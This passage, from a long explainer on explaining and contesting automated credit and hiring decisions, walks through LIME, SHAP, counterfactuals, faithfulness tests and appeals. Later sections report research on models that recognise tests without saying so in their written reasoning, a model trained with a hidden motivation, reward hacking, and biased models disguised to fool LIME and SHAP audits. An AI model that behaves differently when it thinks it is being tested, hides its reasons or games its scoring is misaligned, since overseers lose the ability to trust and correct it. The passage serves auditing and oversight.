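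Here f is the bank's model, and L measures how poorly g approximates f near the applicant. L is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, with each squared difference multiplied by a closeness weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of inputs g may use.

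Suppose the bank varies Marta's three numbers directly and keeps the neighbourhood narrow. LIME would estimate that, for people like her, each extra €1,000 of income adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of repayment, each extra point of utilisation subtracts about 1, and each missed payment subtracts about 15.

Marta learns from this how sensitive the model is to small changes in her data, but not why she got 43%. The straight line also becomes less accurate further from her current data. If she used it to work out how much she would have to earn to be accepted, she would get about €56,500, but the model would still refuse her at that income because the true figure is about €57,000. With a more irregular model, the error could be much larger. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's random sampling adds further uncertainty.

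LIME may be more useful to developers than to applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject and would not help it classify new text. A similar test could show a bank's developers that their model depends on an accident of how the bank collected its data.

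### SHAP: dividing up the difference from average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, a form of feature attribution. Feature attribution explains an output by giving each input a number for its contribution. SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and a baseline among the inputs. Each input's share is a Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it.

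The method starts from the model's average output, when it knows nothing about the applicant. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of input i is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already revealed, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output given the inputs in S. The sum covers every set that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in expected output when i is added to S.

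The order matters if the bank explains Marta's chance of repayment in percentage points. This calculation uses the average for any input not yet revealed, which is a common shortcut:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −6.3 points | −24.3 points |
| Utilisation first | −7.4 points | −23.1 points |
| Average, which SHAP reports | −6.9 points | −23.7 points |

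Each row adds up to the full drop from 73.1% to 42.6%, apart from rounding. Missed payments add nothing in any order because Marta's record is average.

In log-odds the order makes no difference, because the model adds its terms. If the inputs are independent, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Marta's shares are −0.30 for income, −1.00 for utilisation and 0 for missed payments. They match the formula exactly, and the bank could write to her: "Your score was below average mainly because you use 55% of your card limits, and partly because of your income."

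Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing up the score that has three properties. The shares must add up to the model's output for that person. A missing input must get no share. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Ordinary LIME does not guarantee all three, but Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights that makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values. That version, Kernel SHAP, avoids testing every combination of inputs. Three inputs have only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each additional input.

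The proof does not tell the bank what to compare Marta with. Her share of 0 for missed payments doesn't mean that the missed payment was harmless. Without it, her log-odds would have been 0.30 and her chance of repayment 57%. The share is 0 because the average applicant has missed one payment too. Suppose the bank compares her instead with a typical approved applicant, who earns €48,000, uses 20% of her limits and has missed no payments:

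| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with a typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Utilisation | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −0.60 |

Both columns are correct, but a refusal letter based on the first column would leave out the missed payment, and Marta would have no reason to check whether that record was right. The bank should therefore choose a baseline deliberately and name it in the explanation.

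*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between how much an input contributes to a score and how much it adds to what the lender already knows about default risk from the rest of the record. For example, high utilisation might lower Marta's score a lot but add little information about her risk if she has already missed several payments. SHAP measures the contribution to the score, so it can support a statement about what the model did but not one about how likely Marta is to default.

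### Counterfactuals: searching for the nearest approval

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) want an explanation to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it and show her what would produce a better result in future. They argue that a counterfactual explanation can do all three without describing the model's internal logic. The CJEU later suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

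A computer finds the counterfactual by searching for an imaginary applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x but gets the result she wanted. For a given λ, it minimises

> λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output for the imaginary applicant is from the target y′, which for Marta is a 70% chance of repayment. The second part is the distance between the two applicants. The computer finds the best x′, increases λ to penalize missing the target more heavily, and searches again until the output is close enough. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

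The search also needs a way to compare a change of €1,000 with a change of one percentage point. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

> d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of (size of the change ÷ MAD of that input)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical person is from the median. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

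Marta needs another 1.147 in log-odds. She could get this by lowering her utilisation to 26%, since 1.147 ÷ 0.04 is about 29 points, or by raising her income to €57,000, since 1.147 ÷ 0.05 is about 23. Erasing the missed payment would be enough if her utilisation also fell to 41%, but not on its own. Suppose the MAD is 20 points for utilisation, €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. The utilisation change then has a distance of about 1.4 and the income change about 2.3, so the search returns the utilisation change. If incomes varied twice as much, the income change would have a distance of only 1.1 and the search would return it instead, even though neither Marta nor the model had changed.

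The bank could now tell her, "If you had been using 26% of your card limits, we would have approved the loan." This is more useful for planning than a list of contributions, but it doesn't mention her income. It is better to give her both options because, as Rudin points out, the best advice is whatever is easiest for the particular person, and the bank usually doesn't know what that is. Paying down a card may be easier for Marta than raising her income by two-thirds, but someone about to start a better job might find the opposite. The search can also suggest impossible changes. Górski notes that a person may be able to cancel a credit card but can hardly become younger.

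Wachter and colleagues had similar problems when they tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a crude measure of distance, the search produced impossible values, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the MAD version, it produced realistic exam scores. For the two Black students in the example, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result.

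The method also assumes that changing one input would not affect the others. But a person who earns €23,000 more might also pay off her cards, and would then need a smaller rise. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because counterfactuals can be used to find mistakes in a person's data, and a mistake in one record need not affect the others.

### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

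A bank with a complex model might want to know which method best meets its legal duties. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten post hoc methods, most of which they selected because at least 10 of 30 surveys discussed them. Besides LIME and SHAP, these were:

- surrogate decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP, which imitate the model with readable rules
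- partial dependence plots (PDP), which show how the average prediction changes with an input, and ICE plots, which draw a separate curve for each person
- Anchors, which finds a short rule that almost always leads to the same prediction
- CEM, which looks for a minimal set of features that is enough for the decision, and for features whose absence it depends on
- DiCE, which produces several different counterfactuals

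They rated each method from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited") on seven properties in three groups. Faithfulness covers whether the explanation includes all the inputs that mattered and no others. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether someone could manipulate the result. Complexity covers how short or detailed the explanation is.

A lawyer on the team then decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The final score is the average of the required groups, with a maximum of 1. A method gets no score if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as a general description of the model when the law requires reasons for one decision.

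| Duty | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|
| Explaining a decision to the affected person (Article 86) | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Information and oversight for deployers (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

SHAP came first for every duty, mainly because it had top ratings for including the right inputs and good ratings for stability. Under Article 86, the published ratings and formula give SHAP, DiCE and CEM the same score, 0.67, and LIME the lowest of the nine eligible methods, 0.40.

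The rankings are less reliable than their decimal scores make them look. Anchors got the lowest possible rating for stability, so a bank that ran it twice on the same refusal might get two different rules. It still came second under Article 86 because it got full marks for brevity, and the formula lets brevity make up for instability. A person who receives a short but unstable explanation is probably worse off than the score implies. The scale also starts at 0.2, because a method that completely lacks a property still gets one point out of five.

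The ratings are expert opinions. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for first estimates, reviewed them against published research and changed every one. They did not run the ten methods on a common set of decisions. When they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, the rankings stayed the same, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way. They say the scores only compare these ten methods with each other and do not prove compliance.

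The study also excludes inherently interpretable models, so Alice's bank cannot use it to judge whether using SHAP on a complex model is better than reading the weights of a simple one. And it covers only the AI Act, while Alice's right to an explanation of her credit score comes mainly from the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. The results are most useful for making a shortlist, which the bank should then test on its own model.

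### Matching the method to the reader

No single method suits everyone who needs an explanation. The table below gives a reasonable starting point. Its last column assumes that the bank has checked each explanation against the model.

| Audience and duty | With an interpretable model | With a complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer: interpreting and overseeing the score (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | The weights or curves, and what each input contributed in this case | SHAP values for this case, and partial dependence plots for how the model usually behaves |
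| Refused borrower in the EU (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); credit directive, Article 18(8)) | The contributions of her own data in plain words, and one or more counterfactuals | SHAP values in plain words with a named baseline, and counterfactuals that the bank has run through the model |
| Refused borrower in the US (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | The inputs that cost her the most points | The inputs with the largest negative SHAP values; a counterfactual alone could omit a principal reason |
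| Rejected job applicant (AI Act, Article 86) | The main contributions, and how the recruiter used the score | SHAP values or a stable short rule, and how the recruiter used the score |
| Regulator: technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV) | The whole model, with its test results | SHAP summaries, surrogate rules and partial dependence plots, with the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative |
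| Regulator: discrimination | The whole model, and approval rates by group | A summary of the inputs most related to group differences, and approval rates by group |

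## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

According to the formula, Marta's card utilisation lowered her score more than three times as much as her income did. Suppose the bank writes to her that it refused her mainly because of her income. She earns €6,000 less than the average applicant, so she would probably believe it. Neither she nor the loan officer could find the mistake by reading the letter, because the reason it gives sounds plausible.

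The letter lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, including anything objectionable. Sovrano and colleagues, for example, count an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows that a model discriminates. Marta's model is simple enough that anyone can check the letter with arithmetic. For a complex model, the bank has to test the explanation, and each of the usual tests can miss some errors.

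### Changing the inputs

In a deletion test, the bank replaces one of an applicant's inputs with a neutral value, such as the average, and runs the model again. The more an input mattered, the more the output should change. Marta's predicted chance of repayment is 43%. It rises to 50% with an average income and to 67% with average utilisation, so the letter cited the wrong input.

An insertion test starts from the average applicant, who has a 73% chance, and adds Marta's inputs one at a time. Adding just her utilisation lowers that chance to 50%, while adding just her income lowers it only to 67%.

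The results of both tests depend on which changes the bank tries. Replacing Marta's one missed payment with the average has no effect, since the average is also one. The tests can also fail if either of two inputs would be enough for a refusal. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or uses more than half of their card limits. If an applicant has done both, deleting only one input leaves the refusal in place, and the bank might conclude that neither mattered unless it also tries deleting them together.

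Replacement values can also create impossible applicants, such as someone with no card debt who uses 55% of her limits. The model was trained on nobody like that, so its output for her is poor evidence of how it treats real people. The bank could instead remove the input from the data and retrain the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who use post hoc explanations often lack the access this requires. Retraining also produces a different model, which may use a related input in place of the missing one.

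### Running the explanation again

LIME and some counterfactual searches involve random choices, so they can explain the same refusal differently on different runs. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods for stability and gave five of them, including LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE, the lowest possible mark. SHAP and partial dependence plots got the highest marks, with four out of five each. The bank can measure stability on its own model by explaining one refusal 100 times and counting how often the main reasons stay the same.

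It should also compare nearly identical applicants. If Marta's explanation changes completely when her income rises by €100, the method may be faulty, or the model may treat the two incomes differently. In the second case, a faithful explanation would have to change too.

Variation matters less for counterfactuals, because several can be true at once, as they were for Marta. The bank can confirm each one by running it through the model.

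A stable explanation can still be false. A program that blamed income for every refusal would give the same answer every time.

### When methods disagree

The bank could also explain the same refusal with two methods and check whether the explanations match. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always did this, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One had seen an applicant's bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

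The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. They measured agreement in six ways, such as the share of top inputs that two methods had in common and whether they ranked those inputs in the same order. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs. Random sampling was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers either ran the methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

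Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 academics and industry practitioners and asked which they would trust if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two explanations can disagree and both be true. For Marta, LIME gives missed payments a large effect and SHAP gives them none, because LIME measures the effect of a small change and SHAP measures the difference from the average applicant. A mismatch is a reason for the bank to investigate, but it doesn't show which explanation is false, if either is. Even agreement doesn't prove that both are true, since similar methods can make the same mistake.

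*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. A bank that did this might send more consistent letters explaining its decisions. But agreement between the methods would then be weaker evidence that an explanation is true to the model, because the bank had trained the model to produce that agreement.

### Trying the method on a model whose logic is known

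The most direct way to test an explanation method is to use it on a model with a known formula, such as Marta's, and see whether it recovers the formula. But a method that works on a linear model with three inputs can still fail on the bank's real model, where nobody knows the correct explanation to check against.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test the methods that produce these maps on large networks without knowing the correct explanation. The researchers scrambled a trained network's weights and checked whether the map changed. If the map looks the same before and after, it cannot reflect anything the network learned.

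The first test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. The second test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than guessing on new images.

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. With some other methods, a bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers randomised several layers, although the map's values no longer matched the originals. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model, produced very similar pictures. This is a serious risk in medicine, because a doctor might trust a map that neatly outlines an organ but has nothing to do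 with the diagnosis.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this result depends on the task. When images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use the original check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier. A bank could adapt it by retraining its model on shuffled repayment records. If the explanation of Marta's refusal hardly changed, the bank should reject the explanation method. Passing would show only that the explanation depends on the model, and a misleading explanation can depend on it too.

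### Models built to look fair

These tests are meant to find honest mistakes, but a company may also want to mislead people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can disguise a biased model so that both methods give innocent-looking explanations while its decisions about people in the data remain biased. They demonstrated this with extremely biased, racist classifiers on several real datasets, including COMPAS.

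Researchers have since looked for defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) doubt that any defence can be complete. They argue that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same criteria to every group. To certify this, an assessor would have to know what the model would do if the same person belonged to another group. The assessor cannot work that out from observed data without making assumptions about cause and effect, such as whether the person's income or address would also be different.

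A regulator should therefore never accept a clean SHAP chart as proof that a model is fair. Even an honest bank should check its explanations separately for each group, because Popoola and Sheppard also cite earlier research that found explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities.

### What SHAP values cannot tell an applicant

Explanations can also mislead when the method works exactly as intended. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

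- A method is complete if an applicant's values add up to the difference between her score and the average score.
- It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, the value for each input depends only on that input's own curve.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method widely used for neural networks.

Suppose two models score applicants using only card utilisation. Both give an applicant with 55% utilisation a score of 40, and both have an average score of 70. By completeness, her SHAP value is 40 − 70 = −30 in each. In the first model, the score falls steadily as utilisation rises, so using slightly less of her limits would raise her score. In the second, the score is lowest at 50% and has started to rise again by 55%, so using slightly less would lower it. She cannot tell from the SHAP value which model scored her.

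The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone sees only the attributions and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often a rule for answering is right when the output would rise, and how often when it would fall, each time on the model where the rule does worst. A coin toss is right half the time in both cases, and no rule based only on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better result in both. The same limit applies to judging whether the output responds to an input at all.

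The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes someone outside the range of changes in question. One such person in the training data is enough. Second, the bank's type of model is flexible enough to represent many functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can. Linear models are not that flexible, so the theorem does not apply to Marta's.

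This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, although that conclusion does not generally follow.

SHAP values can still correctly divide up the difference between an applicant's score and the average, but they don't justify advice to the applicant. Before telling someone that lower utilisation would have helped, the bank should lower that input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and found that repeatedly querying the model can outperform more complex methods.

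### The reasons a language model writes down

A language model can write an explanation of its own output. Suppose an employer uses one to rank CVs, and it places an applicant, Omar, near the bottom with the comment that he lacks management experience. The employer can easily check his CV to see whether he lacks this experience, but it is harder to find out whether that is why he ranked low, because the model could have generated a plausible comment for almost any ranking.

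The employer can adapt the deletion test by adding management experience to Omar's CV and ranking it again, then restoring the original and changing only his age or name. It should rank each version many times, since a language model's output can vary between runs. If the added experience hardly changes his rank but a younger age improves it, the comment was false. This method can expose a false reason only if someone thinks to test the factor that actually affected the ranking.

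Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but there is evidence that this text can leave things out. Anthropic compared the written reasoning of its Claude models with their activations, the lists of numbers a model computes between reading text and producing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in plain text, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The description scores higher in training when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

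| Setting | Share in which the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while writing code | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations whose users had allowed training on their data | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model's written reasoning never mentioned that it might be a test, so someone who read only that reasoning would have missed a possible influence on the model's behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since the descriptions can be wrong and don't establish that recognising the test changed what the model did. The experiments also didn't involve loans or hiring. Still, they give anyone who assesses a language model on obvious test cases reason to worry that it may treat real applicants differently.

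Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

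### Reading a model's internal activity

Inspecting a model's activations might fill gaps in its written reasoning. Anthropic tested this on a small Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor that could read descriptions of the activations identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that caused it. It succeeded less than 3% of the time with other tools, so the descriptions helped considerably, but even with them it failed in most attempts.

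The descriptions also need checking for faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they used independent methods to confirm their main findings. In one example, a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch this error by checking the text, but an invented motive is much harder to detect. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long document.

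Other tools look for particular concepts or signals inside a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, but caution that their results are preliminary. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has built detectors for that signal.

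On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey argues that tools for inspecting activations directly are becoming more urgent, because less of a model's reasoning may appear in its written output.

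For now, these tools are better for investigating a model than for explaining to Omar why he ranked low. An employer that uses a closed model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, though Anthropic has released versions of its tool for several open models. It is safer to have an interpretable model make the ranking and record what each factor contributed, and to use the language model only to turn that record into a letter. Staff can then check the letter against the record.

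### What an assessor should require

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide evidence of compliance into controls, such as documents and procedures, and tests of how a system behaves. A policy of explaining every refusal with SHAP is a control. It helps to establish who is responsible for the explanations, but not whether Marta's letter was true. Before accepting a bank's explanations, an assessor should also require:

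- the exact model, explanation method, settings and baseline behind the letters, and the ability to run new cases through that model
- deletion tests on a sample of real refusals, including borderline ones, that cover the inputs the letters left out as well as those they named
- the model's output for every statement that a change would have led to approval
- the share of refusals whose main reasons stayed the same over repeated runs
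- results from a second method that works differently, with a reason for each important disagreement
- evidence that the method recovers the logic of a known model, and that its explanations change when the bank scrambles the real one
- all of these results broken down by group, alongside separate tests for discrimination
- for a language model, repeated runs in which the bank changes the stated reason and then other facts, such as age

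The bank should set the pass marks before it sees the results. No law discussed here supplies them, so the assessor has to judge whether they are strict enough. If the main reason changes in 5% of repeat runs, a bank that refuses 10,000 people a year would send about 500 of them a reason that depended on chance. If the bank cannot fix such a problem, it should stop sending those explanations and replace the model with one its staff can read directly.

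## Giving people the means to contest a decision

Suppose Marta's bank has tested its explanations and can truthfully tell her that it refused her mainly because she uses 55% of her card limits. She may accept this and pay down her cards before applying again. But if she thinks the refusal was a mistake, she needs more than an explanation, because the bank can accurately describe how it reached a wrong decision.

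### Recourse and contestation

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the present decision as correct and works towards a better one in future, while someone who contests a decision says it is wrong and wants it reversed. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two need different information. Advice for recourse has to concern things a person can change, such as card debt, but good grounds for a challenge often concern things she can't change, such as age or race. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. The lender gains from helping Marta become a better borrower, but it may prefer that she doesn't find its mistakes.

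Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest many automated decisions but doesn't specify what they must show to succeed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) tries to answer that question.

### When a decision is wrong

They start from the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is "normatively correct" if the applicant would have defaulted. The bank can't know this in advance, so it has to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and choose a threshold, which for Marta's bank is 70%. A refusal is "epistemically correct" if the true chance of repayment among people with the applicant's characteristics is below that threshold.

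A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. If 60 of 100 applicants with identical records would repay, refusing all of them is epistemically correct because 60% is below the bank's threshold, but it is normatively wrong for the 60 who would have repaid. The bank's decision can also be epistemically wrong if the model's estimate of the chance of repayment is inaccurate or the bank has the wrong data.

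Most disputes never reach a court, and a bank can hardly dismiss an argument that follows from its own standards. But Marta can't use this framework to argue that a 70% threshold is too strict or that the bank shouldn't consider her card use. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, such as discrimination, but they don't address those grounds.

### What an absurd explanation proves

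Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this on 1,000 German credit records. One model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, also indicated that asking for more money helped.

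This shows only that the model is probably wrong about one of the two requests. The mistake may be approving the larger loan, so an applicant who appeals on this basis may not win.

Suppose applicants differ only in their true chance of repaying, and a bank lends to anyone whose chance is above 50%. When the true chance is low, the bank's model wrongly doubles it. An applicant with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while a nearly identical applicant with a 26% chance gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The first applicant can fairly complain that the model is inconsistent, but the bank should have refused both because their true chances are below 50%.

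Freiesleben and colleagues prove general versions of this result for three pairs of intuitions and methods:

| Intuition | Method that can expose a conflict | What the conflict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactuals | A wrong decision somewhere near the person's case |
| Improving one factor should not make the estimate worse | LIME | A wrong estimate somewhere nearby, which may not affect any decision |
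| Certain facts should be enough for approval | Anchors | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

The proofs assume that the intuition is right, but sometimes it isn't. Applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but a lender has a good reason to treat them differently if only one can legally sign the contract.

The German model was a decision tree that the researchers deliberately allowed to overfit. It was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of people were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate. The example therefore illustrates the logic but isn't evidence of how often real lenders' models behave this way.

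These conflicts can still be useful. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. If an applicant would have got a loan by asking for slightly more money, someone at the bank should at least review the case.

### Wrong data

The clearest ground for reversal is a mistake in the applicant's data. Suppose Marta owes €2,750 on her cards and the bank's records show a total limit of €5,000, which gives the 55% utilisation in her file. The records omit a second card with a limit of €6,000 that she never uses. Her true utilisation is €2,750 out of €11,000, or 25%. With the correct figure, her log-odds of repayment are

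> 1.0 + 0.05 × (−6) − 0.04 × (−5) − 0.6 × 0 = 1.0 − 0.30 + 0.20 − 0 = 0.90

The applicant's estimated chance of repaying rises from 43% to 71%, which is above the threshold, so the bank should approve the loan. The bank could defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable.

Not every mistake would have changed the decision. If her true utilisation had been 30%, her chance would have been 67% and the bank would still have refused her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model and see the results.

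But Marta first has to discover the mistake. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her at 26% utilisation, she may realise that she is already below that figure. If it tells her that she needed an income of €57,000, which is equally true, she will learn nothing about the missing card. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler approach of showing people the record and asking them to check it. A bank could do this before the decision, when mistakes are easy to correct.

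### Equally good models that disagree

Rudin pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well. These models may still make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The model a bank gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting point for training.

Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models and 30 of them would approve an applicant. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, Freiesleben and colleagues show that this chance is at least

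> the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

The result assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer one of the models. The bank must also choose the comparison models at random and without regard to her case, or it could pick models that produce the same decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as one kind of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong for a case like this one. The 30% is the minimum chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong, and it doesn't establish whether the refusal was right. It is a good reason for a person to reconsider the application, but the bank needs further evidence, or a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt, before reversing the decision.

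*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tests such a rule on data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate models and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. For nearly 70% of these people, all 78 models gave the same prediction, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disagreements were about people whose estimated risk was close to the threshold.

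In this setting, multiplicity would help only a minority of people. It may matter more elsewhere, because earlier studies often found much more disagreement between models, including on COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo also required their models to have similar error rates across groups and to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress, which may have reduced disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which disagreement disproportionately affected people from minority groups.

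Their rule gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call it a "built-in appeal" because people automatically get what a successful objection would have won them. Compared with a single interpretable model, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17% to 31%.

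Singh and Castillo defend this trade partly on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A bank has no comparable duty, and it would probably have more defaults if it lent to everyone whom at least one of its models would approve.

Multiplicity may also matter less when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that earlier research generally did not test whether disagreement between models changes human decisions.

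### Facts the model never had

A decision that is right given the data used to make it can turn out to be wrong once someone considers a further fact. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce dated drafts of her essay, which a fair professor would take into account even if the detection software can't. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They prove that more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker uses it as well as possible.

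That condition is hard to meet in practice. Marta's model has only three inputs, and savings are not one of them, so if she has €20,000 in savings, the formula doesn't show how much they should count. She has to persuade a person at the bank that her savings make her a safe borrower. Her case is stronger if the model predicts poorly in general or if she is close to the threshold.

People may also need an explanation to know which facts to mention. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. He can challenge the prediction only if he knows that the model relied on his diet and understands why that reasoning fails for someone with his condition. Many patients would need expert help to understand why.

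The GDPR's right to express a point of view gives people a legal basis for submitting new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the regulation may also entitle people to what-if access and to information about disagreement between models. This is an ambitious reading, since neither appears in the text.

### Letting people run their own tests

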